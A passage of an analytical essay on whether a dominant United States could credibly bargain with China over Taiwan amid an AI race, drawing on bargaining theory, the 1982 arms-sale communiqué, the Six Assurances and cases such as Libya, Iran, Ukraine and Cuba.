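Real cases don't fit any of these models neatly. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon also cites, argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

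### Could Taiwan trust a promise from Beijing?

A deal would also need a promise from China. If the United States stopped arming Taiwan and China renounced force in return, China would be the side growing stronger, at least around the island, and Taiwan could not be sure how long China would keep its promise.

*A Farewell to Arms?* (Chen, Kastner and Reed 2017) models this problem by placing Taiwan's possible status on a line from 0 (formal independence) to 1 (unification). Each number is also the value China places on that status. China tolerates any status worth more to it than its reservation value, which is its chance of winning a war minus the cost of fighting.

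Suppose Taiwan's present status is worth 0.3 to China, which has a 50 percent chance of winning a war but would suffer losses of 0.3 from fighting it. War is then worth 0.2, less than the present status, so China leaves things as they are and threatens force only to stop Taiwan from moving towards independence. If the United States ends arms sales, China's chance of winning rises to 70 percent and its losses fall to 0.2, which makes war worth 0.5. War is now worth more than the present status, so Beijing will threaten force to make Taiwan move towards unification.

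Taiwan could give way and offer a status worth 0.5, but Chen and colleagues explain why this might not settle the dispute. Taiwan now looks like a separate country, with its own army and elections, and other countries might help it if China attacked. The more it came to resemble Hong Kong, the more an attack would look like an internal Chinese matter, and the less likely the United States would be to step in. Taiwan's first concession would therefore further reduce what China stood to lose from a war, and Beijing could ask for more. Leaders in Taipei who expected this might prefer to risk a war while they still had some chance of help.

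This helps to explain why the two governments argue so stubbornly over phrases such as the "1992 Consensus". Each worries about how the other could use the words later. If Taipei accepts that there is one China, Beijing can more easily tell other countries to stay out, and if Beijing accepts that Taiwan has its own government, other countries may start to treat the island as a state.

Chen and colleagues allow that ending arms sales may not always be dangerous. American weapons may matter little beside China's much larger forces, and the sales are weaker evidence of American resolve than they seem, since American companies profit from them. If ending the sales greatly improved relations between Washington and Beijing, China would have more to lose by attacking.

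American dominance could make Beijing's promise easier to believe, even as it weakens trust in Washington's. If the United States could defeat a Chinese invasion whenever it chose, China would gain little by breaking its word, even against a poorly armed Taiwan. This holds only if Washington would still come to Taiwan's aid. If the deal also ended the American commitment to defend the island, Taiwan would be relying on Beijing's promise and on help that Washington had said it would not give.

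### Land, weapons and chip plants

Most of what the two sides would trade over Taiwan also affects who would win a later war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies a country that will be weaker tomorrow if it gives something up today. He finds that it usually still makes some concessions, rather than refusing them all or fighting before making any.

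A country will keep giving way a little at a time if each concession weakens it only slightly, because each demand is just too small to be worth a war. Suppose that a country's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that war would cost it 1 and that its discount factor is 0.9, as in the earlier example. It then gives up 1 percent of the disputed territory every year until it has none left. If territory did not affect power, the country would give up 10 percent at once and nothing more. The effect of territory on power makes the country concede much less in any one year, but in this case it eventually loses everything.

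How far the concessions go depends on how strongly territory affects the fighting. If a bit more land greatly improves an army's chances, the weaker country eventually gives up all or nearly all of its land. If extra land makes little difference, the concessions stop at a rough balance.

War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power. Fearon's examples include river crossings, mountain passes and the Golan Heights, from which an army can dominate the land below. One side must also prefer fighting to the status quo. It demands the concession, and the other side refuses because granting it would make everything else harder to hold. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. In Fearon's model, any jump can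 lead to war if the countries are patient enough. Powell finds that if war permanently destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to lead to war.

The territories Taiwan governs differ in how much they would add to China's military power. Kinmen lies a few kilometres off the Chinese coast, and the Penghu islands lie about 50 kilometres west of Taiwan's main island. Taking Kinmen would hardly help China invade the main island, but basing aircraft and missiles on Penghu might. The main island would add the most. It sits between the Chinese coast and the open Pacific, and Chinese submarines based on its eastern side could reach deep water quickly. Giving up Taiwan would also make it harder for the United States to defend Japan and the Philippines, so an American government would have to consider what Beijing might want next.

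Weapons are easier to trade in small amounts than territory such as a mountain pass. Because deliveries take years, a freeze on new sales would weaken Taiwan gradually, giving Washington time to see how Beijing behaved. A sudden end to deliveries, or an announcement that the United States would not fight, would shift power abruptly, much as handing over the pass would.

Taiwan's chip plants are an unusual source of power because China could benefit from attacking them even if it could never run them. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened one of China's reasons to leave the plants alone. When Chinese companies could buy Taiwan's best chips, a war would have cut off their own supply. Now it would mainly hurt American AI developers. A war that destroyed the plants might still prevent the power shift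 China feared. Of all the reasons to attack Taiwan, this one fits Powell's theory best, because the attack could preserve China's position rather than only win an island that a stronger United States might take back.

The opportunity may not last. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC had begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part. They suggested that China's reason to strike Taiwan's plants would weaken as American plants became self-sufficient. They also said that politics, above all the Communist Party's wish for unification, would matter more to Beijing than chips. In their view, a weak economy and doubts about the Chinese army gave Xi good reasons to wait.

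New American plants would also give the United States one less reason to defend Taiwan, because it would no longer need the island's chips. Beijing could therefore lose its best chance to slow American AI but gain a better chance of getting Taiwan with little American resistance. The plants are a reason to act soon if Chinese leaders care mostly about the AI race, and a reason to be patient if they care mostly about Taiwan.

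A deal might instead guarantee China a share of Taiwan's best chips. This would restore China's interest in keeping the plants safe, but Washington would have to trust China not to use the chips to catch up.

### Which side is rising?

In the worked example, the United States is the rising power, but the military balance around Taiwan has been moving towards China for years. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* says that from the mid-1950s until about 2004 a Chinese invasion fleet would have been sunk in the strait. The think tank Defense Priorities judges that the balance of conventional forces has since shifted in China's favour. Charles Glaser also based his case for a grand bargain on China's rise.

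If that is still true, the theory applies in reverse. Washington and Taipei have a reason to act early, perhaps by moving towards formal independence while the United States can still protect the island. China's promises are the ones that are hard to believe, because it will be able to demand more in ten years than it can now.

The Toda Peace Institute argues that China believes time is on its side, and that it can outlast the United States and get Taiwan peacefully and without heavy losses. In the institute's view, China would attack only if waiting became more dangerous than fighting. The institute thinks the American war with Iran has made an attack less likely by reducing the chance that power will shift towards the United States.

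Race advocates expect AI to produce such a shift. The two trends could easily overlap, with China gaining ships and missiles every year until an American breakthrough made many of them useless. China's chances in a war would then be best just before the breakthrough, and a Chinese government that saw it coming would be most tempted to attack then.

But a government might not see a shift in power coming. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way spies count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Washington and Beijing could disagree for years about which of them was gaining. The effect is hard to predict. If each government thinks it is rising, neither has a reason to start a preventive war, but neither will offer much, because each expects better terms later. If each thinks it is declining, both have a reason to act first. The essay *Will competition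 over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that before one country builds superintelligence, secrets and commitment problems both add to the danger of war, and that commitment problems add more.

In Fearon's model, the declining country attacks because it correctly foresees its decline. A Beijing that dismissed American talk of superintelligence as hype would have no reason to fight a preventive war over it. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the evidence that persuaded Chinese leaders to negotiate would also show them that their chances in a war were about to get worse.

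## How have earlier promises by stronger states fared?

Beijing has reason from experience to wonder whether an American promise about Taiwan would last. In August 1982, the United States stated that it intended to reduce its arms sales to the island. The sales are now far larger than they were then, and each government blames the other.

### What Washington promised in 1982

When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, they left U.S. arms sales to Taiwan unsettled. Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, wanted the United States to stop the sales within a fixed period, and in May 1982 he sent Ronald Reagan a message through the visiting vice president, George H. W. Bush. Reagan refused to set a date. The negotiations took ten months (Chang 1991, *Negotiation of the 17 August 1982 U.S.—PRC Arms Communiqué*).

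The promise is in the communique's sixth paragraph, reproduced in the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)* (1982). Washington said that it "does not seek to carry out a long-term policy" of selling arms to Taiwan, that its sales would not exceed, in quality or quantity, the level of the years since 1979, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution".

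This wording left much open, since the two governments set no figure or date, agreed on no way to compare new weapons with old ones, and appointed no one to judge. Washington had also picked a generous starting point. In July 1982 Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, cabled James Lilley, the American representative in Taipei, that the proposed ceiling would allow more sales than Taiwan had received over the previous 18 months. The American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy there, has since published the cable.

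In the communiqué, China restated its "fundamental policy" of striving for peaceful reunification. The United States then made its own promise "having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides", and that phrase is the only link between its promise and China's policy. China did not agree in the communiqué that the United States could sell more arms to Taiwan if Chinese policy changed.

The Americans nevertheless believed they had won that point. Talking points for an administration official, in the Reagan Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982* (2020), claim that China had wanted an end date for arms sales and had refused to link them to its peaceful intentions, and that Washington had prevailed on both. In the private memorandum that set his condition for any reduction, Reagan called this link "a permanent imperative of U.S. foreign policy". He also required that Taiwan's ability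 to defend itself not decline relative to China's.

The further rule in Reagan's memorandum could cancel the promise even if China stayed peaceful. China's armed forces were outdated in 1982 and were certain to modernise as the country grew richer. Whenever China acquired better jets, Taiwan would have a claim to better ones too. Beijing knew that Washington expected it to remain peaceful, because American officials said so openly, but it had not signed the memorandum.

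Beijing also asked Washington to delay notifying Congress that the United States would keep building F-5E fighters jointly with Taiwan. Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan against waiting and planned to send the notice within three days of the communiqué.

### What Washington told Taipei

Lilley visited Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, on July 14, a month before the communiqué was issued. He delivered the Six Assurances orally, according to the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today*. Eagleburger's instructions ended with what he called a final assurance, that American arms sales to Taiwan would continue. Washington therefore told Beijing that the sales would shrink towards a final resolution and told Taipei that they would continue. The two statements did not quite contradict each other, since the communiqué set no end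 date, but Beijing and Taipei could each later feel cheated.

The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2023) compares three versions of the assurances. Eagleburger's cable mostly describes the past, stating that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing, to mediate or to take a position on sovereignty. A second cable, which Shultz sent in August for Taipei to publish, promises that the United States will not mediate in the future, but states more vaguely that the American position on sovereignty had not changed. The third version is Senate testimony by John Holdridge, a State Department official. For nearly 38 years, it was the only version the US government had released. Resolutions in seven Congresses cited an assurance about Chinese sovereignty that appears in none of the three versions.

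The tense of the assurances matters in 2026 because it could affect whether Trump has breached them. *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026) reports that analysts think he may have done so by discussing arms sales with Xi in May. But a lawyer could answer that the United States said only that it had not agreed to consult Beijing, which was true in 1982 and does not stop a president from consulting Beijing now. Congress affirmed the assurances in eight laws between 2017 and 2023 without settling which version it meant.

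### The F-16s

For ten years after the 1982 communiqué, Washington kept its most advanced fighters from Taiwan. President George H. W. Bush ended the restriction on September 2, 1992, when he told workers at the F-16 factory in Fort Worth, Texas, that he would let Taiwan buy 150 F-16s. He was two months from an election, which he lost. In his *Remarks to General Dynamics Employees in Fort Worth, Texas* (1992), Bush said "We keep our word" and explained that the communiqué mattered because it promoted peace and stability "through mutual restraint". The State Department, in press guidance now in the George Bush Library (1992), called the sale consistent with this because the aircraft were "configured for defensive purposes".

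This is hard to accept, because the F-16 was a much better aircraft than the F-5E and the order was worth about $6 billion, many times what Taiwan bought in a typical year around 1980. Bush could hardly argue that China had become more hostile either, since he praised the "great strides" Taipei and Beijing had made in reducing tensions. Reagan's rule about relative strength offered a better argument, because China was buying modern Su-27 fighters from Russia, but Bush did not use it in the speech.

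The sale also fits the theory of commitment problems fairly well. In 1982 the United States wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. By September 1992 the Soviet Union had been gone for nine months, and the United States had less to lose by annoying Beijing. But an election and a few thousand jobs in Texas might explain the sale just as well.

Beijing protested, and the two governments argued publicly about what the communiqué meant, but the sale went ahead. Taiwan Today (1992) called the dispute perhaps the worst rift between them in decades.

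### Who broke the promise?

In Beijing's view, Washington promised to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan but increased them instead. In 2022 China Daily put the total since 1979 at more than $70 billion and concluded that the United States was "not a country of its word".

US arms sales to Taiwan have increased, although the 1982 communiqué called for a decrease. Washington notified Congress of more than $28 billion in government-to-government sales from 2015 to mid-2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2025). On December 17, 2025, it added eight more sales worth $11.1 billion, itemised in the US-Taiwan Business Council's *USTBC Comments on Eight Arms Sales to Taiwan* (2025). Gomez and O'Connor (2025) point out in *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, December 2025 Update* that no earlier package was as large. Prices have more than tripled since 1982, but the December package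 is still worth over $3 billion in 1982 dollars. Taiwan will receive those weapons over many years, so the annual increase is smaller than the package's total suggests.

Washington replies that China broke the condition. In her Brookings brief, Glaser names Beijing's failure to honour its pledge of a peaceful resolution as a central reason the sales have continued and improved. Chinese military aircraft rarely crossed the middle of the strait before 2022 but now do so often, and Chinese forces patrol near the island almost every day. China has also sent missiles over Taiwan and rehearsed a blockade. If Reagan's condition counts, it is hard to say China has met it.

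Beijing can answer that it promised only to strive for peaceful reunification. It never renounced force, in 1982 or later, and it has not attacked. It describes its exercises as a response to separatists in Taipei and to the American weapons that encourage them.

The F-16 sale in 1992 came three years before China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and about 30 years before its aircraft began regularly crossing the middle of the strait. Beijing therefore has the better case about 1992, and a Chinese negotiator would probably dwell on that year because it suggests that good behaviour did not protect the promise. Washington has the better case about the 2020s, since an American negotiator could say that the promise could not have survived once China began to threaten the island seriously.

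Beijing has not given up on the communiqué. In September 2026, three sources told Reuters that Xi was likely to press Trump to halt arms sales to Taiwan in line with the communiqué, possibly during their visit to the US National Archives, and that China was offering to put pressure on Iran in return (AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026)). The archives visit went ahead with a late change because the Chinese objected to one document the Americans had planned to show, according to Feng's *Potential Taiwan tension sparked 'last minute' change in Trump-Xi National Archives visit* (2026). Afterwards, the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the visit, while China's foreign ministry included it in its own account (Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026)).

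Beijing would have little reason to raise an American promise 44 years later if it thought such promises were worthless. Xi may only have wanted to embarrass Trump, or to give him an excuse for something he was already inclined to do. But a written promise evidently keeps some value for Beijing even after Beijing decides that Washington has broken it, because Beijing can cite it in the next negotiation.

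### Why the threats of strong states fail

In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), the political scientist Todd Sechser asked why powerful states' threats against weak ones so often fail. He compiled 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to act, and fewer than half brought full compliance.

His explanation is that the weak state is thinking about the next demand. For example, a weak state might expect to lose 50 in a war and 20 by meeting the first demand, after which it could not resist a second demand worth 40. If it sees a 10 percent chance of that second demand, it expects to lose 24 by giving in, so it gives in. If it sees an 80 percent chance, it expects to lose 52, so it fights even though the first demand is worth only 20. A strong state is more likely to make another demand because it would lose less by fighting.

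In Sechser's model, a strong state that knows how much its target fears a second demand compensates for that fear by asking for less at the start, and its threats succeed as often as anyone else's. But it usually doesn't know, and it asks for too much. This would be an argument for a dominant United States to keep its terms modest. Washington might think it was asking China only to accept safety rules for AI, while Beijing wondered what it would have to accept on Taiwan a year later.

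*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, concentrates on why a powerful state's threats are easy to believe and its assurances are not. An example with invented numbers shows how a state can lose influence by becoming stronger. Suppose punishment would inflict a loss of 100 on the target, which at first expects a 70 percent chance of punishment if it refuses a demand and 20 percent if it complies. Complying reduces its expected loss by 50, so it would accept any demand that involved a smaller loss than that. If the strong state then becomes much stronger, the target's estimates might rise to 95 percent if it refuses and 60 percent if it complies. Complying now reduces its expected loss by only 35, so the target will concede less than before, even though it is nearly certain that refusal would be punished.

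Depending on the two estimates, power could easily have the opposite effect. If the stronger state had a long record of leaving compliant countries alone, the 20 percent might not change, in which case greater power would bring more compliance.

Reid Pauly calls the problem the "assurance dilemma". In *The Art of Coercion* (2025) he writes that strong states prevail only about a third of the time, and he develops his explanation through American and allied efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example of Washington destroying an assurance. The United Nations had agreed to lift its main sanctions if Iraq disarmed. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam Hussein could reasonably conclude that he would face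 sanctions whatever he did.

Such records are a seriously flawed guide to what a dominant United States could achieve, because governments mostly threaten countries that have not already given way. The records leave out cases in which a state is so strong that others do as it wishes without being threatened. The success rates therefore probably understate what power can do. They also come mainly from demands on much smaller countries, and from threats made with little or no offer of reward, whereas Aschenbrenner's deal would offer China a reward.

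### Libya, Iran, Ukraine and Cuba

People arguing about whether a weaker country should trust a stronger one often cite four promises, which failed or survived for different reasons.

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. President George W. Bush said that leaders who did so would find "an open path to better relations". Relations did improve, and in 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic ties and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In 2011 Libyans rebelled. When Gaddafi's army moved to crush them, the United States and its allies bombed the army under a United Nations resolution that allowed them to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's government announced that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya defenceless.

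Washington probably made its 2003 deal with Gaddafi in good faith. Nobody had planned the 2011 bombing at that point, and Washington had not promised to stand by if he attacked his own people. This makes the case more worrying for Beijing, because an assurance about one dispute gave no protection in another. China might keep every rule about AI and then find American leaders appalled by how it put down a protest. But China already has nuclear weapons, while Gaddafi had only an unfinished programme that might not have saved him even if he had kept it.

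The United States abandoned its nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president. Under the July 2015 agreement, which also included five other powers, Iran got rid of about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed roughly two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. His supporters argued that the limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles, but those terms had not changed since Barack Obama accepted them.

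In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could immediately revoke a nuclear agreement made without Senate approval. Under the agreement, United Nations sanctions could return automatically if Iran cheated, but there was no comparable penalty if the United States withdrew. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them. American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the present war began on February 28, 2026, according to Madhani and colleagues.

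In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and Ukraine agreed to give up the roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads the Soviet Union had left there. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had promised to consult and, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, to go to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia did not attend.

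American diplomats insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. Ukraine might have had trouble keeping the nuclear warheads it gave up in return, since Moscow controlled the launch codes. If Beijing wanted other governments to back an American promise, it would have to ask exactly what they would do if the United States broke it.

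The promise over Cuba has fared better. In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove his nuclear missiles from the island, and President Kennedy said he would give assurances against an invasion if inspections were allowed there. Fidel Castro refused the inspections, so Kennedy never issued the pledge in full. Even so, Henry Kissinger confirmed the understanding to the Soviet government in 1970, and the United States did not invade Cuba in the six decades after the crisis. The Kennedy administration also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and did so within six months.

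The United States kept its trade embargo on Cuba, and Kennedy approved new sabotage operations in 1963. The pledge covered only invasion, which may be one reason it lasted.

Fear of the Soviet Union cannot fully explain why Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba lasted. After 1991 Cuba had no protector, and the United States was stronger relative to Cuba than it is ever likely to be relative to China. Six successive presidents could have invaded and did not. They probably saw little to gain from occupying a poor island of 11 million people, though perhaps they valued their predecessors' word. Pressure on Cuba has since risen. In January 2026, weeks after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that sold it oil. The promise does not legally bind him, and Kennedy made it to the Soviet Union, which no longer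 exists.

These cases are very weak evidence of how often American promises fail. They are not a random sample, since the Libya, Iran and Ukraine cases are famous because they ended badly. Even if three of five randomly chosen promises had been broken, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent.

Promises that strong states keep on schedule attract much less attention. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand the Panama Canal to Panama by the end of 1999. The Senate approved each of the two treaties with one vote more than it needed. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal, yet he kept to the treaties as president. Although American troops invaded Panama in 1989 and removed its ruler, the United States still handed over the canal on the agreed day ten years later. Trump has since talked of taking it back, but he would have to take it from a country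 that has run it for more than 25 years.

These cases show that particular kinds of failure are possible, but not how likely those failures are for China, which has a nuclear arsenal and an economy many times larger than any of these countries had. A negotiator who knows about Libya will ask whether a promise covers unrelated disputes, and one who knows about Iran will ask what happens after the next election. Comparing Panama with Iran suggests that Senate approval helps a promise last. But the Panama Canal treaties could pass because most senators thought the canal was no longer worth keeping, and that may also be why later presidents left the treaties alone.

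### Can institutions bind the strongest state?

The political scientist John Ikenberry makes the best-known case that a dominant country can make itself trustworthy. In *After Victory* (2001), he compares what the winners did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. A country that has just won can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. Ikenberry argues that to build such an order, the winner has to show weaker states that it will not exploit them, which it can do by joining them in institutions that are slow and awkward to leave.

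Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. It had about half the world's industrial production and, for four years, the only atomic bombs. It then joined NATO, an alliance in which it had to consult far weaker governments, and helped set up international bodies with rules on trade and money. These commitments left the countries unequal but reduced what Ikenberry calls the returns to power, meaning how much a country gains in each dispute from being stronger. The openness of American politics also helped, because allies could see decisions coming and lobby against them in Washington.

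Randall Schweller, reviewing the book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), doubted that institutions had restrained the United States very much. He gave the Soviet Union more credit for that restraint, because Washington needed its allies and treated them well, and they feared Moscow more than they feared Washington. On that view, the real test of whether institutions can restrain the strongest state would come when it wanted something badly and had no rival to worry about.

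The Iraq war of 2003 looks like that test, and it favours Schweller. The United States failed to win the Security Council's approval for an invasion and invaded anyway, over the objections of France and Germany. Ikenberry's side can point out that the United States got less help as a result. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and the United States bore most of the cost of the occupation. Iraq was also outside the alliance. Washington has had overwhelming military power over its European allies for 80 years and has not used it to conquer one, although in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out force to take Greenland from Denmark.

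China would be joining from a different position than West Germany and Japan did. They had lost a war, were under foreign occupation, and wanted American protection from another country, while China would want protection from the United States itself. American institutions in Asia also exist to deter China, and unlike Britain or Japan, China could not count on friends in Congress.

A further difficulty is that, in Ikenberry's own account, a winner accepts restraint because it expects its advantage to fade. It gives up some freedom while it is strong to secure rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. American leaders in 1945 could see that Europe would recover and that the Soviet Union would build a bomb. If American leaders believed that their AI lead would keep growing, they would have much less reason to accept such restraint.

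## Why might Beijing refuse, and what could it do instead?

Beijing officially maintains that Washington has acted in bad faith on its promises about Taiwan. The fullest recent account is the PRC State Council's white paper *The Taiwan Question and China's “Reunification” in the New Era* (2022), published within a week of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei. In it, the government accuses the United States and others of "using Taiwan to contain China" and calls their support for a Taiwanese role in the United Nations "a serious breach of political commitments". It also says that Washington's actions contradict its assurance that it does not support Taiwanese independence.

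The American half of a status-quo guarantee would largely repeat the same assurance in a more formal document. Beijing has already denounced that assurance, at least in public. But a white paper is partly propaganda, and a government can bargain over things it has denounced.

Chinese scholars have written about American intentions more calmly, but hardly more hopefully. Wang Jisi of Peking University, Hu Ran and Zhao Jianwei wrote in *Does China Prefer Harris or Trump?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024) that Chinese strategists had few illusions that American policy would change course in the next decade, whoever won the election. Senate approval might keep a new president from abandoning a predecessor's deal, but it would do little to protect the deal if both parties were hostile to China and only waiting for a chance to act on that hostility.

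Beijing's distrust does not appear to be total. *The Taiwan Card, Repriced* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin after the May summit, suggests that Beijing might welcome American mediation if Washington restrained the independence camp in Taiwan. Mediation would break one of the Six Assurances, but it would suit a distrustful government because Beijing could judge Washington by its actions in Taipei rather than its promises. However, according to the same commentary, Beijing expects ideological deference from Taiwan as part of the "status quo". An American president could therefore prevent any formal step towards independence and still disappoint Beijing if Taiwan's president kept describing the island as a separate country.

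### Fear for the Party

Wang Jisi wrote in *The Plot Against China?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2021) that, in Chinese eyes, the greatest threat from the United States has long been its interference in China's internal affairs, aimed at changing the political system and weakening the Communist Party. He thought the two countries had kept a tacit bargain since the 1970s, under which Washington would not openly try to destabilise China's internal order and Beijing would not deliberately weaken the American-led international order. Many Chinese now believe that Washington has stopped keeping its side of the bargain.

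Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would restore that half. But the old bargain did not rest on goodwill alone, because the United States had no safe way to overthrow the Party even if it wanted to. The Party has also long suspected Americans of trying to overthrow it without force. Document No. 9, an internal directive it circulated in 2013, warned officials against constitutional democracy, "universal values" and an independent press as Western tools for undermining its rule. The Party would see a powerful AI that could talk privately to every Chinese citizen as the perfect version of those tools.

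Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a fairly good reply to this fear in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*: the United States could lose a lot even in a confrontation it won. Even with a decisive strategic advantage, it might prefer trade and its own rapid growth, especially if a few Chinese warheads could still reach American cities. But Delaney also expects that China would not trust the United States to respect Chinese sovereignty once it had such an advantage, given the American record of regime change. The reply is strongest while the United States would lose a lot by attacking the Party, and Chinese leaders would have to bet that this will always be the case.

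This fear limits what any concession on Taiwan can achieve. Even if Washington froze arms sales, opposed independence and withdrew all its military trainers, a leader who expected the Americans to move against the Party next would still see little reason to give up AI.

### Signing as the loser

According to the white paper, Japan started a war in 1894 and forced the defeated Qing government to cede Taiwan by treaty the following year. Chinese schools teach this as part of a century of humiliation that the Party ended. If Washington announced that it had won the AI race and then dictated terms on the same island, that would be about the worst way to present a compromise to the Chinese public.

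In May 1919, students marched in Beijing after the victors of the First World War awarded Germany's former rights in Shandong province to Japan. The government dismissed three officials the protesters blamed, and China's delegates refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles. Xi controls his country far more tightly than that government did, but the Party presents unification as its own "historic mission", so it would have trouble blaming anyone else for giving it up.

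Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed 1,824 people across China in late 2020 and early 2021 for *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan* (2023). Fifty-five percent supported a full-scale war to unify the country, and a third opposed it. Milder policies, including economic sanctions and keeping the status quo until conditions were right, had about as much support, and only 1 percent rejected everything except war. However, only 22 percent would accept the two sides keeping separate political systems if unification was not necessarily the outcome.

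A newer survey by the Carter Center and Emory University seems to contradict this one. Of about 2,200 people questioned in September 2024, 55 percent agreed that China should not use force to resolve the Taiwan problem under any circumstances. Opinion may have softened in between, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. People often agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, which is also why Liu and Li's respondents could support war and patience at once. Some respondents may also have given the answers they thought safest. The results suggest that Chinese leaders could postpone unification without much public anger but could not easily abandon it, which makes a promise with an end date more realistic than a permanent one.

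Who appears to have forced a compromise may matter as much as its terms. In *Can China Back Down?* (*International Security*, 2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about an imaginary crisis with Japan over disputed islands. They were more forgiving of a retreat if their leaders explained it by China's peaceful character or by United Nations mediation, and less forgiving if China had retreated after an American military threat. Taiwan is a far more emotional subject, but the finding suggests that a dominant United States should let Beijing present the compromise as its own idea, which would be almost impossible if Washington publicly declared victory.

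### Time and technology

CCTV+'s *China-Taiwan Question/White Paper* (2022), a state-media summary, quotes the Chinese government's claim that "the wheel of history rolls on towards national reunification" and that nobody can stop it. A government that believes this has little reason to make concessions in exchange for an American promise about the next 20 years, because it expects to need American permission less and less.

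The white paper bases this confidence on China's growing economy, technology and armed forces, which Beijing credits with holding back separatists in Taiwan and their foreign supporters. If time favors Beijing because Chinese power is growing, a large American lead in AI would mean that time was working against it. Beijing could then become alarmed and lose its patience.

That would happen only if Chinese leaders thought the lead decisive, and many influential people in China seem not to. Delaney observes that doubts about whether today's language models will grow into superintelligence are more common among them than among their American counterparts. The government's plans also suggest this view. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption across the economy by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. That target fits a government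 that expects to benefit from using AI widely much better than one that expects the outcome to depend on who builds superintelligence first.

A RAND perspective published in July 2026 argues that AI's value to a country will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption, so a country that adopts AI later but manages those risks better could overtake the leader. If that is right, losing the race to build the best model would do China little harm.

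A leader who thinks superintelligence is hype will refuse a deal because they see no threat to escape. A convincing demonstration of the technology might change that leader's mind, but it would only alarm one who already believed in superintelligence and distrusted American promises.

### Waiting, copying and stealing

Beijing's easiest alternative to a deal is to continue on its current course. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by months, and a follower can save a lot of time by learning from the leader's published work and products. Delaney thinks that if AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can keep stealing models well into a period of rapid progress, the United States may never have a large enough lead to dictate terms.

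In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A stolen AI model would be worth more than files about hardware, because the thief would have the finished result of the training.

If China stole the best American AI model, the American lead would shrink at once but might then start growing again. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave Moscow the American plutonium bomb design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The theft saved time, but Moscow still had to find uranium, build a reactor and train thousands of people. Similarly, China would still need chips to run a stolen model. With a tenth of America's computing power, it could put about a tenth as many copies to work on weapons, science or the next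 model.

Waiting also carries a risk that Beijing may not control. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In this case the attacker would be the United States, and the danger would come when China was about to catch up. If China planned to follow patiently, it might therefore want an American promise after all, to leave its laboratories alone. Race advocates who want strict nonproliferation could not easily make that promise.

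### More warheads

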